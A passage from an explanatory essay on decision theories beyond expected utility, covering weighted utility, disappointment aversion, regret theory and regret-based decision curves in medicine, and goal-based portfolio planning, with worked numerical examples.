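Rank-dependent utility doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a patient squares probabilities and is choosing between a treatment with a certain benefit of 25 units and one with an even chance of 100 units or nothing. Each scores 25. A clinical trial offers to assign the patient to one of them by tossing a coin, which gives a 25 percent chance of nothing, a 50 percent chance of 25 and a 25 percent chance of 100. That scores

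0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75,

so a patient who would happily accept either treatment should refuse to join the trial.

For risk-inclined people the problem is reversed. Someone who raises probabilities to the power of 0.7 finds a sure 61.6 units as good as an even chance of 100, but values a coin toss between the two at 64.9. The best advice would be to toss the coin and then, whichever way it landed, toss it again. Weighted utility never ranks a coin toss between two options above both of them, so a helper who uses it never has to give such advice.

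People often violate betweenness, according to *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994). But the violations are less systematic when experimenters present the mixture in two stages, as a gamble whose prizes are other gambles. A helper who wants to know whether a patient minds random assignment should therefore describe the coin toss first and then the two treatments, because the trial works that way and a single list of final chances may get a different answer.

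### Disappointment aversion

The economist Faruk Gul proposed disappointment aversion, a theory closely related to weighted utility, in 1991. *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2018) calls it one of the best-known alternatives to expected utility. An outcome is disappointing if it is worse than the gamble as a whole. Every disappointing outcome gets the same extra weight, so the helper has to find only one number besides the person's utilities.

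An outcome is disappointing if its utility is below the gamble's score, but the score itself depends on which outcomes are disappointing. The helper therefore has to guess which outcomes are disappointing, calculate the score, and check that it fits the guess. Suppose disappointing outcomes count double. If winning nothing is the only disappointing outcome in B, then B scores 1.10. But $1 million has a utility of 1, which is below that score, so it must be disappointing too. Counting both outcomes double gives a score of 1.05, which is still above 1, so the second guess is consistent. The person should take B, although they will be disappointed if they win only $1 million.

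With these utilities, disappointing outcomes would have to count more than 12.4 times as much as other outcomes for the person to prefer A, the same threshold as before. Gul's theory is simpler than weighted utility, but it explains the same choices only if the person is just as extremely cautious.

Disappointment aversion also satisfies betweenness. Two equally good gambles have the same score, so they have the same dividing line between disappointing and satisfying outcomes. Mixing the gambles changes neither the dividing line nor the score.

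Financial economists have used disappointment aversion to explain why many people with savings own no shares. The client in the earlier example is choosing between cash and a share that is equally likely to gain 50 percent or lose 20 percent. Under expected utility with square-root utility, the client should put everything into the share. If disappointing outcomes count three times, the client should hold only cash, because the possible gain is just 2.5 times the possible loss. Under expected utility with any smooth utility function, a client who faces no other risks should put at least a few dollars into a share that gains money on average, because the utility function is almost straight over such small gains and losses.

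Gul's theory fits people's choices fairly well. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* found that the theory fitted data from nine studies much better than expected utility did. Two theories that weight probabilities also fitted much better than expected utility, so the result doesn't favour betweenness over rank dependence.

The families are especially hard to tell apart using gambles with only two outcomes. If the worse outcome counts k times as much as the better one, the better one gets a weight of p / [p + k(1 − p)], and a helper could just as well treat this as probability weighting. *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries* shows that a betweenness model can closely reproduce prospect theory's usual weights for such gambles, and reports that the model fitted the data from a seminal experiment even better than prospect theory did. Which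 theory is right may therefore matter little to a doctor correcting a patient's answers about a two-outcome gamble. It matters more when the options have three or more outcomes, as B does.

### The case against Buchak's theory

Most work on weighted utility is by economists, but Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, defend it as a philosophical account of how people should choose. They agree with Buchak that expected utility forbids some reasonable preferences, but object that her theory violates betweenness, which they consider a compelling requirement that philosophers have overlooked. They also object that neither her theory nor expected utility lets a person's attitude to risk depend on the stakes, so risk has to matter in the same way whether the person is gambling with loose change or millions.

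The first objection is appealing in the clinical trial. However the coin lands, the patient gets a treatment they consider as good as the other, so it is hard to see what harm the coin could do. But this is close to Savage's argument for judging tickets one at a time, and betweenness is a special case of independence, in which the third gamble is one of the two that the person is comparing. Buchak can reply that the trial has its own spread of good and bad results, so a person who judges gambles as wholes needn't value it the same as either treatment. Anyone who rejects independence because gambles should be judged as wholes, but accepts betweenness, has to explain why the same reason doesn't count against betweenness.

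A further difficulty is Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather flip a coin than simply choose a child. She violates betweenness for a good reason, and Bottomley and Williamson would have to count fairness as part of the outcomes here too. A helper can leave the general question open and ask whether the client would mind letting a coin decide between two options they like equally. A client who wouldn't mind has a reason to prefer weighted utility to Buchak's theory.

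The limitation raised in the second objection is real. Someone who squares probabilities and values every dollar equally will sell an even chance of any prize for a quarter of the prize, however large it is. In weighted utility, the weights can fall as the prize grows, so the fraction can vary with the prize. Suppose the person still values every dollar equally, and a prize of v has a weight of 1 / (1 + v), where v is in units of $100,000.

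| Gamble | Price with squared probabilities | Price with weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $100 | $25 | $49.98 |
| Even chance of $10,000 | $2,500 | $4,762 |
| Even chance of $1 million | $250,000 | $83,333 |

The prices in the last column seem sensible for someone who is relaxed about small bets and careful with large ones, but expected utility gives the same prices if a prize of v has a utility of v / (1 + v). If E is a gamble's expected utility on that scale, the weighted formula has E as its numerator and 1 − E as its denominator. The weighted score is therefore E / (1 − E), which rises whenever E does, so the two methods rank all gambles for gains in the same order. This means that these weights can't produce the Allais choices, and that wanting more caution at higher stakes isn't a good enough reason to give up expected utility.

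Bottomley and Williamson can answer that the two methods describe different people. Expected utility describes someone to whom each extra dollar matters less than the last. Their method describes someone to whom every dollar matters equally, but who is wary of large gambles. The difference affects advice when there is no risk, as it did for the two coffee drinkers.

This answer depends on knowing the utilities from some source other than the person's choices between gambles, because different combinations of utilities and weights can produce the same rankings. In the Allais example, the helper could lower the utility of $5 million from 2.236 to 1.382, change the weight on nothing from 15 to 7.5, and change the weight on $5 million from 1 to 1.618. The ranking of gambles on these three prizes would stay the same. Buchak's theory doesn't have this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia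 of Philosophy, preferences that satisfy her axioms determine a single risk function, and determine the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

### Advice to donors

Donors are the clearest example of people who can get advice based on weighted utility. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies effective giving, released a tool for dividing a budget between global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risk. Users can rank the divisions by expected value, by weighted utility, by a version of Buchak's theory, or by a method that ignores the most extreme results. They can also split their confidence between several of these methods.

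The choice of method can reverse the advice. With expected value, the tool usually gives most, and often all, of the money to reducing existential risk. In one example, a mildly cautious version of Buchak's theory split the whole budget between the other two causes. Rethink Priorities presents the methods as practical ways to balance risk and value, and doesn't claim that any of them defines rational choice.

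Weighted utility is also one of eight "risk profiles" in the model behind two newer projects, a pooled fund and a quiz that recommends how to divide a donation. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* summarises the profile as "The bigger the stakes, the more cautious we get". A result of 0 has a weight of 1. The weight falls towards 0 as a benefit grows and rises towards 2 as a harm grows, and Rethink Priorities can adjust how quickly the weight changes.

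Changing the unit of measurement can change the ranking of options under weighted utility, which never happens under expected utility. Suppose a setting gives a benefit of v units a weight of 1 / (1 + v) and a harm of the same size a weight of 2 − 1 / (1 + v). A project with a 95 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm scores −0.5, so the donor should keep their money. If the helper makes each unit ten times larger, the good and the harm each become 1 unit, the same project scores +0.73, and the donor should give. A helper who uses weights like these has to choose the unit and the setting together, and should test them on simple gambles that the donor has an opinion about.

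Rethink Priorities uses only some of the tool's eight profiles in its current advice. The examples in its *How the Donor Compass model works* use a risk-neutral profile and one that discounts the most optimistic results, but not weighted utility.

There seem to be no comparable examples of doctors or financial advisers using weighted utility to advise individual clients. One likely reason is that a curved utility function already makes a client more careful with large sums, and advisers know how to use one. Another is that weighted utility takes more work, because the adviser needs both a utility and a weight for every outcome, and the client's choices between gambles can't fully separate the two. The theory is more useful to donors. A donor may sincerely believe that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, and still not want to give all their money for a tiny chance of saving trillions.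 Weighted utility lets that donor be cautious without treating each additional life as less valuable.

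## Taking regret into account

In regret theory, an option's score depends on what else the person could choose, because they may later find out that another option would have turned out better and regret their choice. A helper who uses expected utility, rank-dependent utility or weighted utility can score an option without knowing the alternatives.

David Bell published one version of the theory in 1982, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published another that year. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* explored the idea that expected utility appears to fail only because economists describe outcomes by money alone. Someone who gives up money to avoid regret can look inconsistent to an observer who counts only the money. Bell thought that including regret might make expected utility better at both predicting choices and guiding them.

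### Comparing two options state by state

To use the theory, the helper lists the states of the world, meaning the different things that could happen, such as which ticket comes up. The helper then compares the two options within each state. Let x₁ be the value to the person of what option X gives in state 1, and y₁ the value of what Y gives there. The person should choose X if

p₁ × Q(x₁ − y₁) + … + pₙ × Q(xₙ − yₙ)

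is more than zero. The function Q treats being ahead and being behind symmetrically, so Q(−d) = −Q(d), but large differences count more than in proportion. If Q left every difference as it was, the result would be expected utility. A simple choice for Q is to cube each difference, so that a gap twice as large counts eight times as much.

Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have values of 0, 1 and 1.4. Someone who maximized expected utility with these values would take B and D, the riskier option in each of Allais's problems. With cubed differences, the comparison of A with B is

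0.01 × 1³ − 0.10 × 0.4³ = 0.0100 − 0.0064 = 0.0036,

so the person should take A. Missing the larger prize is ten times as likely as losing the million, but the regret is so much smaller that it doesn't make up for this.

The second problem has no single answer until the helper knows how the draws work. If C and D have separate draws, either can win without the other:

| What happens | Chance | Value of D minus value of C | Difference cubed, times chance |
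|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 1.1% | 0.4 | +0.001 |
| Only D wins | 8.9% | 1.4 | +0.244 |
| Only C wins | 9.9% | −1 | −0.099 |
| Neither wins | 80.1% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.146 in favour of D, so the person makes the Allais choices.

If a single draw from 100 tickets settles both gambles, as in Savage's table, C pays on tickets 1 to 11 and D pays on tickets 2 to 11, so D can no longer pay when C does not. The comparison is then the same as between A and B, and C comes out ahead by 0.0036. The person therefore takes the safer option in both problems, as Savage did after drawing up his table.

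With only two options, regret theory obeys the sure-thing principle, because a ticket on which both options pay the same amount adds nothing to the total, whatever that amount is.

### What the helper's display can change

A small change to the tickets can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the helper moves D's winning tickets from 2–11 to 3–12. D still has a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and C still has an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But D now wins alone on ticket 12, and cubing gives that gap of 1.4 a large weight, so D comes out ahead by 0.0132. Expected utility, rank-dependent utility and weighted utility rank the options as before, because they depend only on the chances within each option.

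This complicates the advice to lay out Allais's options in a table of numbered tickets when asking a client to reconsider. Savage thought the table had helped him notice a mistake. But someone who cares about regret and had pictured two separate draws would also switch from D to C on seeing the table, without accepting any new principle, because the table describes a different problem from the one they had pictured.

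The helper can check by asking the question twice, once with shared tickets and once with C and D in separate boxes. A client who chooses C with shared tickets but D with separate boxes is probably thinking about regret. If the client chooses D both times, the choice needs some other explanation, such as extra weight on bad outcomes.

Displays also affect people's choices for reasons other than regret. In 1993 Chris Starmer and Sugden found that much of what had looked like regret in earlier experiments came from splitting an event into parts. People gave a prize more weight when it appeared in two columns of a table than in one, even though its total chance was the same. So the helper should compare the client's answers only between displays with the same number of columns.

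The calculation above assumes that the person will learn what the rejected option would have paid. If nobody draws a ticket for the gamble they turned down, they have less to regret. In experiments that the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues published in 1996, people's choices between gambles depended on which results they expected to learn. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay found in 2007 that people bid more in sealed-bid auctions when they expected to learn the winning bid if they lost, presumably because they didn't want to discover that a slightly higher bid would have won.

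A helper who takes regret into account should therefore describe how the options' outcomes are actually related and whether the client will find out what the rejected option would have brought. An investor can look up the price of the share they didn't buy, and two shares in the same industry will often rise and fall together. A patient who has an operation usually doesn't find out how they would have done without it. If the helper invents a link between the options to make them easier to compare, the client may base their choice on regrets they will never have a chance to feel.

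### Preferences that go in circles

The more serious worry about regret theory is that it allows a person to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Here is an example with one draw from a bag containing a red, a white and a blue ball:

| Bet | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Y | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| Z | $300 | $100 | $200 |

Each bet gives an equal chance of $100, $200 or $300, so a criterion that depends only on chances and prizes must rank them equally. But a person who values every dollar equally and cubes the difference between two bets' prizes on each color prefers X to Y. X pays $100 less than Y on red and on white, but $200 more on blue. The $200 difference counts eight times as much as a $100 difference, so it outweighs the other two together. For the same reason, the person prefers Y to Z and Z to X.

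A dealer could exploit this. Someone who holds Y would pay $30 to swap it for X, then $30 to swap X for Z, and then $30 to swap Z for Y. They would end up with the bet they started with and $90 less.

The person will also turn down a plainly better bet. If every prize in Y goes up by $10, Y offers the same chances as X of winning larger amounts, but the person still prefers X. This preference violates dominance, and it may explain why Herweg and colleagues saw such violations only when their display lined up the outcomes for each number on the die.

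Loomes and Sugden did not accept that such preferences are irrational. They argued that having X after turning down Y is a different experience from having X after turning down Z, so the choices need not line up in a single order. They saw nothing irrational in people taking regret into account if they really do feel it. This defence also works against the dealer. Someone who knows that all three bets are available isn't making a series of two-way choices, and in a three-way choice the cycle need not arise. By symmetry, X, Y and Z are then equally good, so there is no reason to pay for a swap.

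*An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) gives axioms for choices among any number of options. Under these axioms, a person's preference between two options depends on what else is available. This removes the cycle, but it gives the helper another way to influence the person, by changing which other options are available.

One simple rule for choosing among several options is to cube each option's shortfall from the best outcome available in each state, then pick the option with the lowest average. Suppose the person can have $200 for certain or a coin toss that pays $410 on tails and nothing on heads. The sure $200 falls $210 short on tails, and the toss falls $200 short on heads, so under this rule the person should take the toss. Now the helper adds a bet that pays $400 on heads and nothing on tails. The original toss then falls $400 short on heads, while the sure $200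 falls at most $210 short, so the person should switch to the sure $200. The added bet changes the advice even though the person would not pick it.

In 2015, Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker reviewed regret theory in a paper subtitled "A Bold Alternative to the Alternatives". The theory is bold because it gives up transitivity, which the other leading rivals to expected utility keep. Anyone who considers transitivity a minimum requirement of rational preference must therefore reject regret theory as a guide to rational choice, however well it predicts what people choose.

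Loomes and Sugden seem to be right that a person can have circular preferences without being confused. But a helper has to ask what the client wants, and the experiments on revising choices most clearly supported two principles that regret theory can violate, transitivity and the principle that removing an option the person didn't pick should not change their choice. Most clients who learned that their advice came from a theory with these effects would probably ask for advice based on a different theory.

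A helper can still take a particular regret seriously. One way, based on Bell's idea, is to ask the client how much money they would give up to avoid it. If a client would pay $2,000 to avoid regretting that they turned down a safe offer, the helper can subtract $2,000 from each outcome in which they would feel that regret, then rank all the options by expected utility. The client can then decide whether $2,000 is too much to give up.

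### Asking doctors and patients to rate their regret

Medicine has the most developed method for using regret in advice. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) starts from the two mistakes a doctor can make when unsure whether a patient has a disease. The doctor may fail to treat someone who needed treatment (omission) or treat someone who didn't (commission). The doctor rates how much they would regret each mistake, from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most they could feel).

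If the disease has probability p, not treating has an expected regret of p × omission, and treating has an expected regret of (1 − p) × commission. Treating causes less regret when p is above

1 / (1 + regret of omission / regret of commission).

With ratings of 80 and 20, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20, so the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of disease is more than 20 percent.

Tsalatsanis and colleagues prefer measuring regret with two rating scales side by side to using the standard gamble, which takes longer and which people find harder. Ordinary rating scales are easy to use but don't require people to give up one thing for another. Two scales side by side are almost as easy, and the ratio between the answers gives the trade-off. The researchers also argue that a question about regret draws on a doctor's intuition as well as on deliberate reasoning.

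### The same threshold as expected utility

Despite its name, the method does not use the distinctive part of regret theory. It defines the regret of omission as the utility of being treated when ill minus the utility of going untreated when ill. The regret of commission is the utility of being left alone when healthy minus the utility of being treated when healthy. Neither difference is cubed or otherwise stretched. Expected utility recommends treatment when

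p × (benefit to the ill) > (1 − p) × (harm to the healthy),

which gives the same threshold, and Tsalatsanis and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas are "exactly the same" as those in an earlier method based on expected utility. The threshold can't produce the Allais choices or a cycle.

The difference would be large if the method used Loomes and Sugden's rule. Suppose a treatment does four times as much good to a patient who needs it as harm to one who doesn't. Under expected utility, the doctor would treat patients whose chance of needing it is above 20 percent. With cubed differences, that threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 64), or about 1.5 percent, so the doctor would treat almost everyone.

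Some of this extra weight may come from the ratings. A doctor who is asked about regret may give a missed cancer a higher number than the loss to the patient would justify. The choice doesn't show whether this has happened, because with two options and two states, any threshold that regret theory can produce is also the threshold of some utility function. The equations therefore can't settle the practical measurement question, which is whether people answer more accurately when the helper asks about regret than when the helper asks about benefits and harms.

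### Regret-based decision curves

A doctor often has a statistical model that estimates each patient's chance of disease, and treats patients whose chance is above some threshold. A decision curve shows, for each threshold, whether following the model causes less regret than treating every patient or treating none.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men with raised blood levels of the protein PSA, which can be a sign of prostate cancer, 250 have the disease. Using a threshold of 20 percent means treating an unnecessary biopsy as a quarter as regrettable as a missed cancer. At that threshold, the model selects 400 men for biopsy, including 220 of the 250 with cancer.

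| Policy | Missed cancers | Unnecessary biopsies | Total regret, in missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Biopsy everyone | 0 | 750 | 187.5 |
| Follow the model | 30 | 180 | 75 |

Repeating the calculation at other thresholds gives the curves. Tsalatsanis and colleagues did this with an unpublished model for prostate biopsy. Following the model caused the least regret at thresholds between 8 and about 43 percent. Below that range, biopsying everyone did as well as the model, and above it, biopsying nobody was best. The researchers concluded from talking to clinicians that reasonable thresholds run from 10 to 40 percent, so any doctor whose threshold is in that range should use the model.

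The exact ratings still matter for individual patients. In a made-up example, one doctor rates omission at 50 and commission at 10, which gives a threshold of about 17 percent. Another rates them 70 and 60, which gives a threshold of 46 percent. A man with a 20 percent chance of cancer would get a biopsy from the first doctor but not the second.

Real doctors differ at least as much. *Italian survey about intraperitoneal drain use in distal pancreatectomy* reports answers from 106 respondents about placing a drain after pancreatic surgery in case pancreatic fluid leaks. The median regret rating was 80 for wrongly leaving out the drain and 2.5 for placing a useless one. Half of the thresholds were at or below 7 percent, but a quarter were at 35 percent or more, so the advice for a patient with a 10 percent risk of a leak would depend on the surgeon.

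Low ratings also make the threshold unstable. If regret for omission is rated 80, raising the rating for commission from 2.5 to 10 raises the threshold from 3 to 11 percent, and few people can say reliably whether a mild regret is a 2.5 or a 10.

More importantly, the surgeons rated their own regret. A surgeon may dread a complication because colleagues will discuss it or the patient might sue, but neither is a reason for the patient to want a drain. A doctor should ask for the patient's ratings, or at least explain whose ratings the recommendation is based on.

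### Choosing between hospice and further treatment

*Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) adapts the method for people who are terminally ill. In the United States, Medicare rules call for hospice referral when a patient has six months or less to live, but many patients enter hospice only days before they die. The patient, or a relative deciding for them, rates their regret at continuing treatment when the patient should have gone to hospice, and at choosing hospice when the patient should have continued treatment. Ratings of 50 and 25, respectively, give a threshold of 33 percent, and the method recommends hospice if the chance of dying within six months is at least that high.

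The patient's chance of dying comes from a model called SUPPORT. In an earlier trial, giving doctors the model's predictions had not improved patients' care, and Tsalatsanis and colleagues suspected that this was because nothing connected the predictions to a decision. They drew decision curves from the records of 8,329 seriously ill adults in hospital. The best policy was hospice for everyone at a threshold of 10 percent, following the model at 40 percent, and continuing treatment for everyone above about 92 percent. They also built a prototype website where patients could see the recommendation without seeing their chance of dying.

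The questions treat hospice as the wrong choice for anyone who lives longer than six months, but a patient who wants to be at home and free of side effects might be glad they chose it however long they live. Wording such as "unnecessary treatment" and "necessary life-sustaining treatment" could also raise or lower the ratings. A helper could instead ask about concrete events, such as spending the last month of life in hospital or dying sooner than they would have with treatment.

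Tsalatsanis, Hozo and Djulbegovic (2015) wrote that nobody had tested the threshold model in a real-life setting, although doctors had known of it since the 1970s. Djulbegovic, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2016) then tested it in *Eliciting regret improves decision making at the end of life*, enrolling 178 consecutive adults who knew that their illness was terminal. According to the Journal of Clinical Pathways, the patients came from two hospitals in Tampa, 85 percent agreed with the model's recommendation, and the model correctly predicted the eventual decision of 72 percent.

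These are encouraging results for a few minutes of questions, but they don't establish the improvement claimed in the title. The group had said in 2011 that it was planning a randomised trial, but this was a cohort study, so it can't show whether the patients decided better than they would have after an ordinary conversation. Some may have agreed out of deference, as some participants in the experiments on axioms seem to have done. The prediction rate is also hard to judge without knowing how many patients chose hospice. If 70 percent had chosen it, a doctor who always predicted hospice would have been right almost as often. If both percentages cover all 178 patients, at least 13 percent agreed with the recommendation and then did something else.

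The group has also studied "acceptable regret", which is how much regret over a wrong decision a person could live with. Knowing this amount could help predict whether people will follow the advice. For example, a doctor whose threshold is 17 percent may still be uncomfortable about withholding a biopsy from a man with a 10 percent chance of cancer. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and Djulbegovic (2017), in *Acceptable regret model in the end-of-life setting*, concluded that terminally ill patients need to be highly certain before they will forgo what the doctor recommends.

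### Anticipated regret and the regret people later feel

Taking regret into account relies on people's forecasts of their own feelings. If the forecasts are wrong, the helper may give up something the person values to spare them a regret they would never have felt. *Challenges in shared decision making in advanced cancer care* describes patients who wanted to start a new line of treatment because they feared they would regret not doing so. Such a patient accepts side effects to avoid regret they might not feel.

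The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked commuters how much they would regret missing a train by one minute or by five. The commuters expected the narrow miss to feel worse. Those who had missed a train regretted it equally in both cases, and less than the others had predicted. People seem to forget how easily they will blame something other than themselves, such as a slow ticket barrier.

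Findings about missed trains may not apply to cancer, and medical studies have mostly measured the regret people feel afterwards, not the regret they predicted. *Decision regret after partial nephrectomy for benign small renal masses* comes close to measuring regret of commission. It reports on 58 patients who had part of a kidney removed and then learned that the growth was harmless. Their average regret was 13.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 88 percent still thought surgery had been right, though 29 percent would have preferred a biopsy first.

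Regret is sometimes higher. In *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*, 39 percent of 192 patients scored above 25 on the same scale. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* followed people who had decided about life support for a patient in intensive care. Six months later, almost three quarters felt some regret and about one in five felt moderate to strong regret, especially if the patient had died or was severely disabled. A helper who asks only the patient about regret will miss the relative's, which can remain after the patient dies.

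Overestimating both regrets by the same factor would not change the clinical threshold. If a patient rates the two mistakes at 80 and 20 but would really feel 40 and 10, the ratio is still 4 and the threshold is still 20 percent. The advice is wrong when the patient overestimates one regret by a larger factor than the other. If the true figures were 40 and 20, the threshold should be 33 percent, and the patient would get treatment they didn't want at probabilities between 20 and 33 percent.

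*Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on cancer patients' decisions about fertility, distinguishes regret at having decided badly from regret at learning that another choice would have turned out better. Regret theory covers only regret about outcomes. A helper can reduce regret about the decision itself, without changing the recommendation, by making sure the person understands the options and by writing down the reasons for the choice. Before asking for ratings, the helper can also tell the person how patients in the same position felt afterwards. Someone who learns that most people did not much regret an operation that proved unnecessary may want to revise their forecast of their own regret, and the helper should then use the revised ratings.

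## Planning by goals and minimum outcomes

Clients often come to an adviser with a goal, such as paying for college, and an amount they can't afford to fall below. The adviser can plan around these instead of asking about regret. Financial economists developed a method for this from a psychologist's theory of risky choice and a 1950s rule for avoiding disaster.

### Security, potential and aspiration

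The psychologist Lola Lopes thought that theories built on utility functions and probability weights left out people's hopes, fears and plans. *Between Hope and Fear* (Lopes, 1986) explains risky choices by two factors. The first is a lasting disposition. People who want security look mainly at an option's worst outcomes, and people who want potential look mainly at its best ones, much as in rank-dependent utility. The second is the aspiration level, the amount a person hopes or needs to get from the choice at hand. An option is attractive on this factor if it has a good chance of reaching that amount.

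Lopes tested the theory with lotteries of 100 tickets and an average prize of about $100. In the "short shot", one ticket paid nothing and 31 paid the top prize of $130. In the "long shot", 31 tickets paid nothing and one paid $439. Cautious people preferred the short shot, but the choice became harder when the prizes were losses. The largest possible loss in the short shot was then $130, but the chance of losing $50 or less was only 10 percent, compared with 53 percent in the long shot.

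Lopes and Sandra Schneider tried such lotteries on 30 students who had taken the sure gain in all five questions of an earlier test. For gains, the riskier an option was, the less these students liked it. For losses, they liked the middle options best and avoided both the sure loss and the long shots. Lopes explains this as a conflict between wanting security and wanting a good chance of a small loss.

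The first factor can explain the Allais choices. Someone who wants security takes A because B has a ticket that pays nothing. In the second problem, C has 89 losing tickets and D has 90, so they offer almost the same security. Lopes expects people to follow their weaker motive when the stronger one doesn't settle the choice. Here the weaker motive is the wish for potential, which favours D because its prize is larger.

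A fixed aspiration level doesn't by itself lead someone to choose both A and D. Someone who aims for $1 million should take A and C, because C has an 11 percent chance of reaching that amount and D has a 10 percent chance. Someone who aims for $5 million should take B and D. Aspiration alone leads to A and D only if the person aims for $1 million when it is guaranteed and for more when it isn't.

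People seem to shift their aims in this way. One of Lopes's participants chose a lottery because it guaranteed at least $70, then turned it down when the alternative was a sure $100. A helper can't plan around an aim that changes whenever a new option appears. An aim is more reliable when it comes from something outside the choice, such as next year's tuition bill.

Maximizing the chance of reaching a fixed target is consistent with the axioms of expected utility. If the helper gives every outcome that reaches the target a utility of 1 and every other outcome a utility of 0, the expected utility is the chance of reaching the target. Lopes's claim that maximizing the chance of reaching a target violates the axioms is therefore too strong, although they may be violated when the target changes with the options or when a second criterion is added, as in her theory. Davies, in *Rethinking Risk*,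 also argues that treating risk as the chance of missing one's aspirations can be consistent with existing normative theories.

It is unclear how many people choose by aspiration level. In *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, Schneider offered 89 people small prizes for their results in a set of lotteries. Slightly more than half took less risk when a modest result earned a prize, and more risk when only the top two results did. The others didn't change their choices. Those who changed theirs may just have wanted the prize, in which case maximizing expected utility would have led to the same choices.

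In other formal models, people pay special attention to the worst or best outcome. According to *Security and Potential Level Preferences with Thresholds* (2007), these models are consistent with the Allais choices, but people systematically violate them when a bad or good outcome is unlikely. The paper proposes that such outcomes affect people's choices only when their probability is above some threshold. A helper can ask how small the chance of a bad outcome must be before the client stops worrying about it.

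### Safety first

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors choose the portfolio with the smallest chance of falling below a level they would consider disastrous. This became known as the safety-first rule. Lopes connects it to research on subsistence farmers, who plant enough to feed the household and provide seed for the next season before they plant cash crops, which earn more on average but are less reliable.

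Suppose a savings account pays 3 percent for certain, and a share fund returns 6 percent on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 20 percent. Under Roy's rule, a client who needs a return of 2 percent puts all the money in the account, and the higher average return on shares doesn't affect the choice. If the client needs 5 percent, all the money goes into shares, because the account is certain to fall short and the shares have about a 52 percent chance of earning enough.

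So a rule meant to keep people safe can lead them to take risks when they have too little to be safe. Lopes cites evidence that the poorest farmers sometimes devote as large a proportion of their land to cash crops as the richest. That may be sensible if the alternative is certain ruin. But the shares in this example also have a 21 percent chance of losing more than a tenth of the client's money, so the helper should first make sure that the client really needs the 5 percent.

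Lester Telser's version of Roy's rule, published a few years later, is more useful to someone who can bear some risk. The investor sets a limit on the chance of disaster and picks the investment with the highest expected return within that limit.

### Dividing the money among goals

Shefrin and Statman (2000), in *Behavioral Portfolio Theory*, drew on both lines of work to describe how people invest. In their theory, an investor may treat savings as separate layers, one to avoid poverty and another for a chance at riches. The resulting portfolio resembles a mix of bonds and lottery tickets.

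Das, Markowitz and colleagues (2010), in *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts*, turned the idea into a method for choosing investments. One of them was Harry Markowitz, who had founded mean-variance analysis in 1952. The helper and the client take three steps:

1. Divide the money among goals, such as retirement, education and a bequest.
2. For each goal, set a floor (the minimum outcome) and the highest acceptable chance of falling below it.
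3. For each goal, choose the portfolio with the highest expected return that stays within that limit.

A floor can be calculated from the amount of money a client needs. If a client has $300,000 and needs at least $400,000 in ten years, the floor is a return of about 2.9 percent a year. A helper who limits the chance of falling below the floor has to say what period the limit covers, because a 5 percent chance of a bad year in any one year means about a 40 percent chance of at least one bad year in ten, if the years are independent.

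Suppose the floor for one year is a loss of 10 percent, and the client accepts a 5 percent chance of doing worse. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), only 5 percent of them are more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. So a portfolio passes if

average return − 1.645 × standard deviation ≥ −10%.

A portfolio with an average return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 8 percent passes, because 5 − 13.2 = −8.2. Its chance of losing more than 10 percent is about 3 percent. A portfolio with an average return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent just fails, because 6 − 16.4 = −10.4. Its chance of losing more than 10 percent is about 5.5 percent.

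The helper should also consider mixtures of these two portfolios. Even if they always rise and fall together, the client could put 80 percent of the money into the second and still pass, with an average return of 5.8 percent.

Das and colleagues give an example with three investments: a bond, a low-risk stock and a high-risk stock. Their expected returns are 5, 10 and 25 percent, and their standard deviations are 5, 20 and 50 percent.

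| Goal | Floor | Chance of missing it | Bond | Low-risk stock | High-risk stock | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | −10% | 5% | 54% | 27% | 19% | 10.2% |
| Education | −5% | 15% | 38% | 35% | 27% | 12.2% |
| Bequest | −15% | 20% | −79% | 96% | 83% | 26.4% |

The negative figure means the client in effect borrows 79 cents for every dollar set aside for the bequest and invests the borrowed money in stocks. If 60 percent of the savings is for retirement, 20 percent for the bequest and 20 percent for the third goal, the client has no net borrowing overall, because the retirement account and the third account hold enough bonds to offset the borrowing in the bequest account.

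Some floors can't be combined with a low enough chance of falling below them. With these investments, every portfolio has more than a 5 percent chance of losing money. If the client will accept only a 5 percent chance of falling below the floor, the highest floor available is a loss of about 2.3 percent. A client who insists on a floor of zero needs a different investment or has to accept a higher chance of a loss.

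The method also takes as given how the client divides the money among accounts, although this can matter as much as the floors. If the client moved the whole bequest account into the retirement account, the expected return on all their savings would fall from 13.8 to 10.6 percent, and its standard deviation from 20.3 to 13.1 percent.

### How far this departs from standard theory

In one common form of mean-variance analysis, the helper picks the portfolio with the highest value of

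expected return − (γ / 2) × variance,

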